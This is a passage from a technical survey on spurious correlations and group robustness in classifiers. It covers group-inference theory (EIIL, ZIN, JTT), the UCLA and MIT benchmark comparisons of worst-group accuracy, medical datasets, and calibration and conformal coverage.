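A classifier that used only shape would score 75% on CMNIST and 10% on MCOLOR, while one that used only colour would score 10% on CMNIST and 85% on MCOLOR. ERM and LfF therefore rely mainly on colour in both datasets, and EIIL relies mainly on shape in both. Colour is the better predictor in the pooled data, so EIIL's reference model probably learns colour, and EIIL then trains a model to ignore colour, which is right for CMNIST but wrong for MCOLOR.

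Averaged over CMNIST and MCOLOR, ERM, LfF and EIIL all score between 42% and 48%, which is worse than guessing, while IRM scores 75.6%. The failure is not visible in training accuracy, which for EIIL is 72.5% on CMNIST and 74.0% on MCOLOR.

### Auxiliary information

Lin and colleagues' own method, also called ZIN, uses an additional variable $Z$ for each example, such as its date or location. A function $\rho(Z)$ divides the data into $K$ environments while the model learns features $\Phi$ and a classifier $\omega$:

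$$\min_{\omega, \Phi} \; \max_{\rho,\, \omega_1, \dots, \omega_K} \; R(\omega, \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ R_k(\omega, \Phi) - R_k(\omega_k, \Phi) \right]$$

Here $R$ is the average loss, $R_k$ is environment $k$'s contribution to it, and $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted to that environment alone. The bracket is zero if the shared classifier is the best one for environment $k$. It is positive if the features relate differently to the class there, so the penalty discourages the use of spurious features.

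ZIN recovers the core features under two conditions. Let $H(Y \mid X)$ be the entropy of the class $Y$ given $X$, which measures the uncertainty about the class that remains once $X$ is known.

1. Once the core features are known, $Z$ must add no information about the class, so $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$ for every $\rho$.
2. For each spurious feature $X_s$, some division $\rho$ must change its relationship to the class, so that $H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z))$ is greater than zero.

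The method can discard core features if the first condition fails and keep spurious ones if the second fails. The proof also assumes that the model is flexible enough, that every feature carries some information the others lack, and that adding a feature cannot hide the instability of a spurious one.

In process A, knowing the environment leaves the uncertainty given $X_1$ at 0.811 bits but lowers the uncertainty given $X_2$ from 0.610 to 0.595 bits. This difference is so small that $\lambda$ must exceed about 24 before $X_1$ alone scores better on the objective than both features together.

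$Z$ must not be a direct cause or an effect of the class. Lin and colleagues tested this on satellite data, training on land outside Africa and testing in Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% with location as $Z$ but 62.5% with climate variables. They attribute the lower score to the climate variables containing information about the type of land cover. ERM scored 58.3% and EIIL 64.8%.

The information must also come from outside the inputs and classes. If $\rho$ could depend on the class, it could assign each class to its own environment, which would make even the core features look unstable. EIIL could do this because it gives every training example its own environment probability, and only its fixed reference model guides it towards a useful division.

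Auxiliary information can take more work to annotate than group labels. On a CelebA task where the class is smiling and the spurious attribute is gender, ZIN's worst accuracy across test environments was 47.6% with one auxiliary annotation per image, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. ERM scored 47.6%, and IRM scored 75.0% with environments divided by gender, which takes only one label per image. One of the seven annotations, high cheekbones, may also depend on whether the person is smiling, which would violate the first condition. ZIN makes more sense when a variable such as the date is already available.

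### Assuming that the spurious feature is stronger

Without auxiliary information, most methods assume that the spurious feature is easier to learn or more predictive than the core feature. This assumption rules out process B, in which the core feature is the better predictor.

Another experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how much EIIL depends on this assumption. They generated data with one core and one spurious feature and changed the strength of the spurious correlation halfway through the time period. The table shows the lowest accuracy across four test environments, in order of the spurious feature's advantage in training:

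| Core feature matches class | Spurious feature matches class, on average | ERM | EIIL | ZIN, using time | IRM, environments known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| 80% | 85% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| 90% | 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| 80% | 90% | 15.1% | 56.4% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| 80% | 95% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 65.3% |

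EIIL does better as the spurious feature becomes more dominant, while the other methods tend to do worse. When the core feature is stronger, EIIL is 40 points worse than ERM.

In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) try to assume less. They study graphs, such as molecules, in which one part determines the class and another is spurious. They assume that each spurious part's relationship to the class differs between at least two environments, and that one of the two parts, which can be either, is consistently the stronger predictor. They say the second assumption resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample.

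However, both processes in that example satisfy these assumptions. The spurious feature is stronger in both environments of process A (80% and 90%, against 75%), and the core feature is stronger in both environments of process B (85%, against 80% and 70%). The two processes produce identical pooled data, so these assumptions do not determine which one generated the data. Chen, Bian and colleagues' theorem must therefore also rely on its other assumptions, that the size of the core part is known and that an assistant model's correct and incorrect predictions separate the variation in the spurious part.

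Their method, GALA, did well in experiments whether the core part or the spurious part was the stronger predictor. When the core part matched the class 70% of the time and the spurious part 90%, GALA scored 72.5% and ERM 42.7%. But the experiments do not test the counterexample, because no two of their four synthetic datasets differ only in which part is core and which is spurious.

### How many errors are minority examples

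Even if the reference model favours the spurious attribute, its errors may not identify the minority groups well. Garg and colleagues derive the share of minority examples among these errors for a two-class task.

Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of the training examples follow the spurious correlation, and the model predicts the class that the attribute suggests with probability $1-\epsilon$. On examples that follow the correlation, the model is wrong only when it departs from the attribute, so these errors make up a fraction $\epsilon\rho$ of the data. On the exceptions, it is wrong whenever it follows the attribute, which adds $(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)$. The minority share of the errors is therefore

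$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

For the Waterbirds training set, where $\rho = 0.95$, this gives:

| How often the model follows the background | Majority errors | Minority errors | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 240 | 100% |
| 98% | 91 | 235 | 72% |
| 95% | 228 | 228 | 50% |
| 90% | 456 | 216 | 32% |
| 80% | 911 | 192 | 17% |

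Minority examples make up more than half of the errors only if the model follows the attribute more often than the attribute matches the class. A stronger correlation makes this condition harder to meet. If the attribute matches the class 99.5% of the time and the model follows the attribute 98% of the time, minority examples make up only 20% of the errors.

At 80%, the errors still include 192 of the 240 exceptions, but they include far more majority examples. If JTT repeated each error 50 times, exceptions would make up about 16% of the examples in an epoch, compared with 72% if the errors were exactly the 240 exceptions.

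The routing that Garg and colleagues measured on Waterbirds suggests that the minority share of the hard branches is well below 72%. Their trees sent 92.3% of landbirds on land and 89.5% of waterbirds on water to the easy branches. If the remaining majority images went to the hard branches, and the same rates held in the training set, minority examples would make up about a third of the hard branches, which is still nearly seven times their share of the data.

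Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition under which the spurious feature dominates early in training. They analyse a very wide network, using an approximation that makes its training mathematically tractable. If the two features have strengths $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$, the condition is

$$\beta_s(2\rho - 1) > \beta_c$$

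Under this condition, majority examples have a loss below $\log 2$, the loss of a random guess between two classes, for an initial period, while minority examples have a loss above it. The condition requires the spurious feature to be at least 11% stronger than the core feature at the 95% correlation of Waterbirds, and more than five times as strong at 60%. The theorem guarantees that this period exists but does not give its length, so it does not determine when to stop training the reference model.

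### Several spurious features and unequal classes

A reference model that uses only spurious features can still produce inadequate groups. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, derive two necessary conditions for methods such as IRM, which look for a relationship to the class that is the same in every group:

- No combination of spurious features may predict the class in the same way in every group.
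- The ratio between the classes must be the same in every group.

EIIL's groups meet both conditions on coloured digits, but on MultiNLI the ratio between two of the classes was 2.87 in one inferred group and 0.17 in the other. With these groups, a model whose predictions have the same relationship to the class in both groups must depend on the spurious feature.

The first condition can fail when there are two spurious features. Suppose one matches the class 95% of the time and the other 90%, independently within each class. A reference model that uses both will follow the stronger one when they conflict, so its errors are the examples where the stronger feature is wrong. The weaker feature still matches the class 90% of the time among both the errors and the correct predictions, so it looks like a core feature, and the final model can keep using it.

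Chen, Xiong and colleagues propose a method that divides the data more finely by the reference model's predictions and reweights the classes within each group. They prove that it removes the spurious features, but only when the reference model is ideal.

### The cost of learning when environments are known

Knowing the environments makes recovery possible in Lin and colleagues' example, but it is not always enough. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study how much data and computation recovery requires. In their main model, the data have $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ are core and $d-k$ are spurious. There are $m$ environments with $n$ examples each. The spurious features in environment $e$ are

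$$X_s^{(e)} = \mu^{(e)} Y + \text{noise}$$

where $\mu^{(e)}$ describes how strongly each spurious feature follows the class. A separation parameter $\gamma$ measures how much these relationships differ between environments. Recovery then has three requirements:

1. **Diverse environments.** If $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the core features. If the differences between environments cover all $d-k$ spurious directions, the core features are identifiable except in degenerate cases. This requires at least $d-k+1$ environments, although fewer can be enough when the data have additional structure.
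2. **Enough data.** When the environments cover every spurious direction well, the critical number of examples per environment is proportional to $k(d-k)/(m\gamma^2)$. Well below this number, every estimator can have a large error. Above it, the best achievable squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data required.
3. **Feasible computation.** In some cases, an exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate amount of data, but any fast algorithm would also solve another problem that Zhou and colleagues assume to be intractable. This barrier therefore depends on an unproved assumption.

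Zhou and colleagues list four kinds of structure that make efficient recovery possible:

- The core features involve only a few of the measured variables.
- A matrix that compares the environments clearly separates core from spurious directions.
- Simple statistics, such as correlations with the class, change between environments for spurious features but not for core ones.
- Core and spurious features are uncorrelated within each environment.

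In simulations with four environments and 20 features, four of them core, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features identified from 20%, the same as random selection, to 100%. Covering every spurious direction would have required 17 environments, so the sufficient condition in the first requirement can be far stricter than necessary.

Their evidence from real images is weaker. On Waterbirds, group DRO's WGA rose from 79% in the low-diversity setting to 87% in the high-diversity one, but ERM, which doesn't use the environments, improved more, from 68% to 84%. The high-diversity setting also removed the spurious bias that the environments shared, which probably explains much of the improvement.

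*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that even when the environments are known, a stable relationship to the class is not enough to identify the direct causes of the class. Any larger set of features that includes all the direct causes and no effects of the class is also stable. The direct causes are the smallest stable set only if the environments meet two conditions.

For group inference, the quality of the inferred groups limits $\gamma$. If a reference model follows the Waterbirds background 98% of the time, the background matches the class in 28% of the model's errors and 99.9% of its correct predictions, a gap of 72 percentage points. For a model that follows the background 80% of the time, the gap is only 16 points. If $\gamma$ is proportional to this gap, the second model's groups require about 20 times as much data as the first's. This estimate is rough because the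 errors also include many birds that are hard to recognise, so the core feature's relationship to the class may also differ between the groups.

### Consequences for the standard benchmarks

The impossibility result does not imply that group inference will fail on the standard benchmarks, where the spurious attribute is usually easier to learn. Fazla and Hashemi found that, for landbirds on land in Waterbirds, a network's output for the background alone converged much faster than its output for the bird alone. Zhou and colleagues consider coloured digits, CelebA and Waterbirds to be close to the tractable case, where simple correlations reveal the spurious features.

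Success on these datasets, including XRM's on coloured digits, therefore shows that the assumption holds there, but not that a method can recognise a spurious feature. If colour had been the core feature and the pooled training data had stayed the same, XRM would have inferred the same groups and trained the final model to ignore colour.

Waterbirds also differs from Lin and colleagues' example because the bird always determines the class, while the background sometimes doesn't match it. If the background were the core feature and the bird the spurious one, the spurious feature would match the class in every training example. Anyone who assumes that spurious correlations have exceptions and core features have none could, in principle, tell the two apart from the pooled data. In practice, this is hard to exploit because a large network can memorize the exceptions. Where the class labels are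 noisy, as they may be for toxic comments, the core feature has exceptions too, so this distinction disappears.

The result also explains why group-inference methods benefit so much from a validation set with group labels. On MCOLOR, such a set would show that EIIL fails, and a practitioner could return to ERM, which scores 62 points higher. Tuning on EIIL's inferred groups would instead favour the model that ignores colour, because those groups rest on the same mistaken assumption.

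## Benchmarks that run the three families side by side

Two benchmarks, one from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), each train methods from all three families under one protocol. Their results can be used to estimate how much accuracy group labels add on real datasets. Theory can show when group inference works but not the size of this gain, and scores from different papers are hard to compare because each paper trains and tunes its models differently.

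### Design of the UCLA benchmark

Joshi and colleagues released the UCLA benchmark in 2023 and later revised it. The revised version cites conference proceedings from May 2024, so it is at least that recent. It compares ERM with eight methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, UrbanCars, SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun, and on a variant of SpuCoSun whose spurious feature is faster to learn. For each method and dataset, they followed three steps:

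1. Draw 16 random hyperparameter settings from a grid and train a model with each.
2. Keep the three settings with the highest WGA on group-labelled validation data.
3. Retrain with each of the three settings from three random seeds, and report the best average.

The study involved more than 5,000 models. Every method had group labels for tuning, so the group-inference methods' scores don't apply to settings with no group labels.

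Sixteen draws also cover a larger share of some grids than others. On SpuCoAnimals, the grid for ERM, group balancing and group DRO has nine settings, while the grids for EIIL and SPARE have 128 each. The protocol is therefore more likely to find the best setting for methods with few hyperparameters.

The networks differ between datasets too. On Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars, Joshi and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. SpuCoAnimals consists of ImageNet images, so for the two SpuCo datasets they used a ResNet-50 pretrained with CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, and trained only its final projection layer. On these datasets, even the group-known methods could change only how the network uses its features, much as DFR does.

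### Worst-group accuracy by family

The table shows WGA for every method, with the mean over the five datasets in the last column:

| Method | Family | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 80.1% | 78.7% | 56.8% | 39.0% | 29.3% | 56.8% |
| JTT | inference | 83.1% | 81.5% | 68.3% | 57.4% | 55.8% | 69.2% |
| EIIL | inference | 83.5% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 64.9% | 65.9% | 74.4% |
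| SPARE | inference | 91.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% | 76.5% |
| SSA | validation | 85.1% | 89.4% | 78.7% | 64.4% | 68.7% | 77.3% |
| DFR | validation | 90.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 66.5% | 67.3% | 79.1% |
| Group DRO | known | 85.7% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 77.3% |
| Group balancing | known | 88.1% | 88.6% | 82.7% | 69.9% | 69.9% | 79.8% |
| PDE | known | 90.3% | 91.0% | 84.3% | 70.1% | 67.6% | 80.7% |

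Taking the best method of each family on each dataset gives:

| Dataset | Group inference | Validation-group | Group-known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.6% (SPARE) | 90.6% (DFR) | 90.3% (PDE) |
| CelebA | 86.5% (SPARE) | 89.4% (SSA) | 91.0% (PDE) |
| UrbanCars | 80.5% (SPARE) | 81.9% (DFR) | 84.3% (PDE) |
| SpuCoAnimals | 64.9% (EIIL) | 66.5% (DFR) | 70.1% (PDE) |
| SpuCoSun | 65.9% (EIIL) | 68.7% (SSA) | 69.9% (group balancing) |

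On four of the five datasets, WGA rises with the number of group labels used in training. On those four, the best group-known method leads the best group-inference method by 3.8 to 5.2 points, and the best group-inference method achieves 63% to 90% of the best group-known method's improvement over ERM. On Waterbirds, the best group-inference method leads by 1.3 points.

The choice of method within a family can matter more than the choice of family. SPARE's mean is 4.2 points below PDE's, but JTT's is 7.3 points below SPARE's. Picking the best method in each family after seeing the test scores also overstates how well every family would do in practice, because a practitioner has to choose in advance. Some of the gaps are also uncertain. On UrbanCars, SPARE trails PDE by 3.8 points, but SPARE's standard deviation across three seeds is 3.9.

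Group-known methods lead on SpuCoSun only because of group balancing, whose result needs checking. Its WGA (69.9%) and average accuracy (79.1%) on SpuCoSun are identical to those on SpuCoAnimals, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Without group balancing, the best group-known score on SpuCoSun would be PDE's 67.6%, below SSA's 68.7%.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that group balancing beats group DRO on all datasets. In their results, balancing leads by 2.4 to 4.4 points on four of them, but group DRO leads by 0.8 points on CelebA. They suggest that group DRO is harder to optimize because its group weights constantly change. The benchmark contains no text data, so it doesn't include MultiNLI, the largest known exception, where Idrissi and colleagues found group DRO 8 points ahead of balancing.

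ERM is unusually strong on CelebA, with a WGA of 78.7% compared with 41% to 48% in the papers quoted earlier. Its average accuracy is only 83.4%, below the 85% or so that a classifier could reach by labelling nobody as blond. Tuning on WGA probably favoured a model that gives up accuracy on the common class. The average accuracies in this benchmark therefore don't measure how much average accuracy robust methods lose relative to a normally tuned ERM model.

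### More groups and more classes

Joshi and colleagues argue that more groups make the problem harder for every family. They measure this by the gap between average accuracy and WGA, which they say grows almost linearly: at most 5 points with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and 18 with sixteen. Averaging the published scores of the eight methods gives a different pattern:

| Dataset | Groups | Classes | Mean gap, eight methods | PDE's gap |
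|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 4 | 2 | 3.4 points | 1.0 points |
| Waterbirds | 4 | 2 | 6.9 points | 2.1 points |
| UrbanCars | 8 | 2 | 12.7 points | 7.9 points |
| SpuCoAnimals | 8 | 4 | 13.0 points | 8.6 points |
| SpuCoSun | 16 | 4 | 15.1 points | 10.1 points |

The gap more than doubles between four and eight groups but grows by only about two points between eight and sixteen. The ordering still supports their claim. They attribute the trend mainly to tuning, because one hyperparameter setting has to suit more minority groups. On SpuCoSun, they also found that group DRO gave very different weights to minority groups of the same class and size, which may cause it to overfit one of them.

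Part of the increase is statistical, because the lowest of sixteen noisy measurements tends to be lower than the lowest of four. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group. If a model's true accuracy were 78% in all sixteen groups, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 73% on average. This noise alone would produce nearly half of PDE's gap.

WGA also depends on the images and the network. Joshi and colleagues masked out the middle of every SpuCoSun image, where the spurious object covers the scene, and trained with ERM. WGA was 71.3%, only 1.4 points above the best method's result on unmasked SpuCoSun. With the original scenes, without the added objects, it was 82.8%. Most of the shortfall on SpuCoSun therefore seems to come from how well this network recognises partly hidden scenes, not from the number of groups.

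The three families kept their order when Joshi and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, also pretrained with CLIP. On SpuCoSun, PDE's WGA rose from 67.6% to 89.2%, and its gap shrank from 10.1 to 4.8 points with the same sixteen groups. DFR reached 87.9% and SPARE 86.1%. Group balancing, which had the best score with the ResNet-50, reached only 77.7%, the lowest of the five methods they tested besides ERM.

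To examine the effect of the number of classes, they compare UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals, which both have eight groups. They report that methods with a higher WGA tend to have a lower average accuracy with four classes, but find no such pattern with two. They suggest that harder classification problems require minority examples that represent their class well, so repeating any minority example is no longer enough.

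The published averages support this only weakly. Across the eight methods, the correlation between WGA and average accuracy is 0.09 on UrbanCars, −0.37 on SpuCoAnimals and −0.65 on SpuCoSun. JTT has the lowest WGA and the highest average accuracy on both SpuCo datasets. Without it, the correlation is 0.52 on SpuCoAnimals and 0.18 on SpuCoSun.

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that none of these comparisons is controlled. The UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals experiments differ in the number of spurious attributes, the pretrained network and the size of the smallest group, which is about 10 images in UrbanCars and 500 in SpuCoAnimals. Random guessing also scores 50% on UrbanCars, which has two classes, but 25% on SpuCoAnimals, which has four. A closer comparison would be between models trained on only the birds in SpuCoAnimals, which form a two-class, four-group dataset, and models trained on the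 birds and dogs together.

### An earlier benchmark with three levels of label access

The MIT benchmark, *Change is Hard*, covers more datasets but fewer recent methods. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, using 16 random hyperparameter settings per algorithm and three seeds. (SPARE's first author is a different Yang.) The group-inference methods are JTT, LfF and CVaR DRO, so the results for that family predate SPARE and XRM.

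Its main contribution is to run the same algorithms with three levels of access to group labels: on training and validation data, on validation data only, and nowhere. Each cell shows WGA at these three levels, in that order:

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 / 69.1 / 69.1% | 72.0 / 71.0 / 71.2% | 91.0 / 89.0 / 89.0% | 78.6 / 73.1 / 73.1% |
| CelebA | 62.6 / 57.6 / 57.6% | 70.0 / 66.0 / 48.3% | 90.4 / 86.3 / 73.7% | 89.0 / 78.5 / 68.3% |
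| CivilComments | 63.7 / 63.2 / 63.2% | 64.3 / 64.3 / 51.0% | 69.6 / 66.5 / 64.4% | 70.6 / 69.5 / 61.5% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 / 69.5 / 66.4% | 69.1 / 68.4 / 65.1% | 68.5 / 63.8 / 63.8% | 76.0 / 69.3 / 64.1% |

The levels differ in how models were selected as well as in labels. When both sets had labels, Yang and colleagues selected models by their WGA on the test set to show the best possible performance, which inflates the scores at that level. ImageNetBG, one of their datasets, has no group labels, yet ERM's score on it rises from 76.8% to 81.0% under this selection.

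When training labels are missing, group-based algorithms treat each class as a group, so Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst class. DFR also appears to treat classes as groups, because its scores on Waterbirds and MultiNLI are the same whether it has validation labels or no labels. Therefore, only the highest level tests DFR as Kirichenko and colleagues designed it.

DFR's 89.0% on Waterbirds without group labels is also less impressive than it looks, because balancing the classes in the evenly split validation set balances the groups too. CelebA's validation set isn't evenly split, and DFR's worst-group accuracy there falls from 90.4% with group labels to 73.7% without them.

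Yang and colleagues summarise each algorithm by its average over all 12 datasets, but three columns of the summary do not contain WGA. For Living17, a dataset of animal photographs, the column contains average accuracy. For the medical dataset MIMICNotes, the summary gives ERM a score of 83.1%, while the detailed results give a WGA of 18.7%. Averaging the other nine datasets gives:

| Algorithm | Labels on both sets | No group labels |
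|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.7% | 62.3% |
| JTT | 67.6% | 61.2% |
| DFR | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Group DRO | 73.9% | 66.6% |

Without any group labels, JTT does slightly worse than ERM. CVaR DRO also averages 61.2%, and LfF only 52.7%. All three of these early group-inference methods do worse than CRT, a simple method that refits the last layer with class-balanced sampling and averages 68.5%.

### Which kinds of shift the methods improved

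Yang and colleagues also ask which kinds of problem the methods solve. They describe an input as a core feature $x_c$ and an attribute $a$, and write the probability of class $y$ as

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_c \mid y)}{P(x_c)} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_c)}{P(a \mid x_c)} \cdot P(y)$$

They assume that the first factor is the same in training and testing. The second changes when the attribute's distribution changes, and the third when the class proportions change. The attribute factor matters only if the core feature leaves some doubt about the class, for example because the network cannot see the bird clearly. From this formula, they derive four basic shifts:

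- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute goes with a class in training but not in testing.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some values of the attribute are rare in training.
- **Class imbalance:** some classes are rare in training.
- **Attribute generalization:** the test data contain attributes that are missing from training.

Real datasets mix these shifts. Yang and colleagues measure the spurious correlation with normalized mutual information, which is 0 if the attribute and the class are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. It is 0.67 for Waterbirds but only 0.11 for CelebA, 0.04 for MultiNLI and 0.02 for CivilComments. Waterbirds is an extreme case, so a method that does well on it may be poorly suited to the others.

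In the fully unlabelled setting, balancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy (WGA) by an average of 8.1 points on datasets where spurious correlation dominates and 11.9 points where class imbalance dominates. It made no difference for attribute imbalance and lowered WGA by 0.4 points for attribute generalization. Balancing the data used to train the features helped only with attribute imbalance, by 1.1 points.

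In the two benchmarks, the group-known family has its clearest advantage under attribute imbalance. Yang and colleagues place MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays, in this category. With group labels on both sets, group DRO beat ERM by 9.2 points on MultiNLI and 5.5 points on MIMIC-CXR, while JTT and DFR were within 2.3 points of ERM on both.

No family made reliable progress on attribute generalization. In ImageNetBG, models train on ordinary photographs and are tested on objects with random backgrounds. Without group labels, the best algorithm scored 78.2%, ERM 76.8%, and DFR 74.4%. As with missing groups, reweighting can't make up for examples the training set lacks.

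NICO++, another dataset of this type, gives almost no usable evidence. Yang and colleagues planned 50 test images for each combination of class and attribute, but several algorithms have a WGA of exactly 33.3%, which is impossible with 50 images. Some test groups must be much smaller, so a single image can change the score by many points.

### Medical data

Four of the MIT datasets are medical. MIMIC-CXR (Boston) and CheXpert (Stanford) contain chest X-rays, and the model detects whether an X-ray shows any disease. The groups combine this label with race and gender. In MIMICNotes, the model predicts from clinical notes whether a patient will die, and gender is the attribute. CXRMultisite combines the two X-ray collections so that 90% of patients with pneumonia come from Boston and 90% of those without it come from Stanford. This makes the hospital a spurious attribute, as in the pneumonia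 classifiers that relied on metal tokens.

| Dataset | Group labels | ERM | JTT | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | both sets | 68.9% | 67.3% | 68.9% | 74.4% |
| MIMIC-CXR | none | 68.6% | 64.9% | 67.1% | 67.4% |
| CheXpert | both sets | 50.2% | 61.3% | 71.7% | 74.5% |
| CheXpert | none | 41.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% | 74.7% |
| MIMICNotes | both sets | 18.7% | 65.9% | 6.7% | 72.6% |
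| MIMICNotes | validation only | 24.2% | 65.9% | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| CXRMultisite | both sets | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.2% | 19.3% |
| CXRMultisite | validation only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Class imbalance is the main problem on CheXpert and MIMICNotes. About 90% of the examples belong to one class, and balancing the classes helps as much as using group labels. The best score on CheXpert is 76.0% with group labels and 75.8% without them. DFR's 6.7% on MIMICNotes reflects unstable training, since its average accuracy varied by about 20 points between seeds.

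On CXRMultisite, all three families fail. ERM reached an average accuracy of 98.3% by predicting that nobody has pneumonia. The best algorithm with full group labels, a version of CRT that weights the groups, reached a WGA of only 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points.

With validation labels, DFR's balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracies on the two classes, is 90.4%, but its WGA is 0.6%. A classifier that only identified the hospital would score about 90% and 0%, so balancing the classes seems to have replaced a model that misses pneumonia with one that identifies hospitals. The rarest group has only 574 of the 338,134 training images, so even with full labels, DFR and group DRO have few exceptions to the correlation between hospital and pneumonia to learn from.

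### One method, many published scores

The two benchmarks also report different results for the same method on the same dataset. JTT's WGA on Waterbirds was 83.1% in the UCLA benchmark and 71.2% in the fully unlabelled setting of the MIT benchmark, compared with 86.7% in the original paper by Liu and colleagues and 85.6% in the tests of Idrissi and colleagues. Missing labels don't explain the MIT figure, because JTT scored only 72.0% in that benchmark with full labels.

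The search range is a more likely cause. Joshi and colleagues got their best JTT result on Waterbirds with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a very strong penalty on large weights. Yang and colleagues searched learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 and did not list the penalty among the settings they varied, so their search could not have found that setting, however many draws they made.

A third set of scores comes from Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, who refitted only the last layer of a simply trained ResNet-50. The table compares all of these scores on Waterbirds, using full group labels for the MIT benchmark:

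| Method | Original paper | UCLA | MIT | Octadion and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 83.1% | 72.0% | not tested |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 85.7% | 78.6% | 65.4% (last layer only) |
| DFR | 92.9% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 81.2% |
| AFR | 90.4% | not tested | not tested | 68.6% |

DFR varies by only 2.3 points across the first three columns, compared with 14.7 for JTT and 12.8 for group DRO. Its final step has a single hyperparameter, which probably makes it easier to reproduce.

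Many papers copy baseline scores from earlier work instead of rerunning the methods, which can create or hide an improvement. SPARE's 91.6% in the UCLA benchmark is 8.5 points above JTT in the same experiment, but it would be 4.9 points above the original JTT score and 20.6 above the lowest MIT score. JTT's advantage over ERM is 14 points in the original paper but 3 points in the UCLA benchmark, because ERM scores much higher there. Tuning alone can also change scores substantially. Joshi and colleagues used it to raise scores on UrbanCars by an average of 23 points over those in *A Whac a Mole Dilemma*.

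Results also depend on the pretrained network. Yang and colleagues tested six pretrained versions of one vision transformer on Waterbirds. ERM's WGA ranged from 39.6% to 82.7%, with the highest score from the version pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. DFR's WGA varied less, from 75.5% to 90.2%. ERM on a new network can therefore score higher than a robust method on an older one, so comparing scores across networks is weak evidence about which method is better.

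### Precision and calibration

WGA doesn't measure how far users can trust a model's predictions. The precision of a class is the share of examples assigned to it that belong to it. Yang and colleagues found that models with a higher WGA tend to have a lower worst-case precision, the lowest precision of any class. The table shows some of their results with full group labels. Calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

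| Dataset and method | WGA | Worst-case precision | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, ERM | 50.2% | 37.6% | 8.6% |
| CheXpert, group DRO | 74.5% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| CelebA, ERM | 62.6% | 76.4% | 3.3% |
| CelebA, DFR | 90.4% | 63.2% | 8.9% |
| Waterbirds, ERM | 69.1% | 60.7% | 12.9% |
| Waterbirds, DFR | 91.0% | 77.5% | 7.1% |

The trade-off on CheXpert follows from the rarity of one class. If this class makes up a share $\pi$ of the data, and the model classifies a share $s$ of the rare class and $t$ of the common class correctly, the precision for the rare class is

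$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-t)}$$

On CheXpert, $\pi$ is about 0.1. The published accuracies imply that ERM classifies about 55% of the rare class and 90% of the common class correctly, which gives a precision of 39%. Group DRO classifies about 79% of both classes correctly, which gives a precision of 29%. Group DRO finds more of the rare class, but its extra mistakes on the common class outnumber the extra rare cases it finds, because the common class is about nine times as large.

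On Waterbirds, DFR improves WGA, precision and calibration together, so the trade-off between WGA and the other two is not inevitable. It appears when a method raises WGA mainly by predicting the rare class more often. On Waterbirds, DFR instead makes the network better at telling the two classes apart.

### Coverage of the worst group

A model can also express uncertainty by returning a set of possible labels. Octadion and colleagues studied whether such sets are reliable for the worst group. They used conformal prediction, which works as follows:

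1. On held-out calibration data, compute a score for each example that is high when the model's output fits the true label poorly.
2. Find the threshold that 90% of these scores do not exceed.
3. For a new input, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

The returned sets contain the true label for about 90% of all inputs, but this coverage can be much lower within a group. Let $\pi$ now be the worst group's share of the calibration data, and let $F_w$ and $F_o$ be the coverage of the worst group and of all other examples. With a target of 90%, the worst group's shortfall is

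$$0.9 - F_w = (1 - \pi)(F_o - F_w)$$

In one experiment on Waterbirds with CLIP features, the worst group made up 2.5% of the calibration data, and ERM's coverage for it was 51%. The formula then gives 91% coverage for the rest of the data. Because the worst group is so small, one extra point of coverage elsewhere offsets its 39-point shortfall.

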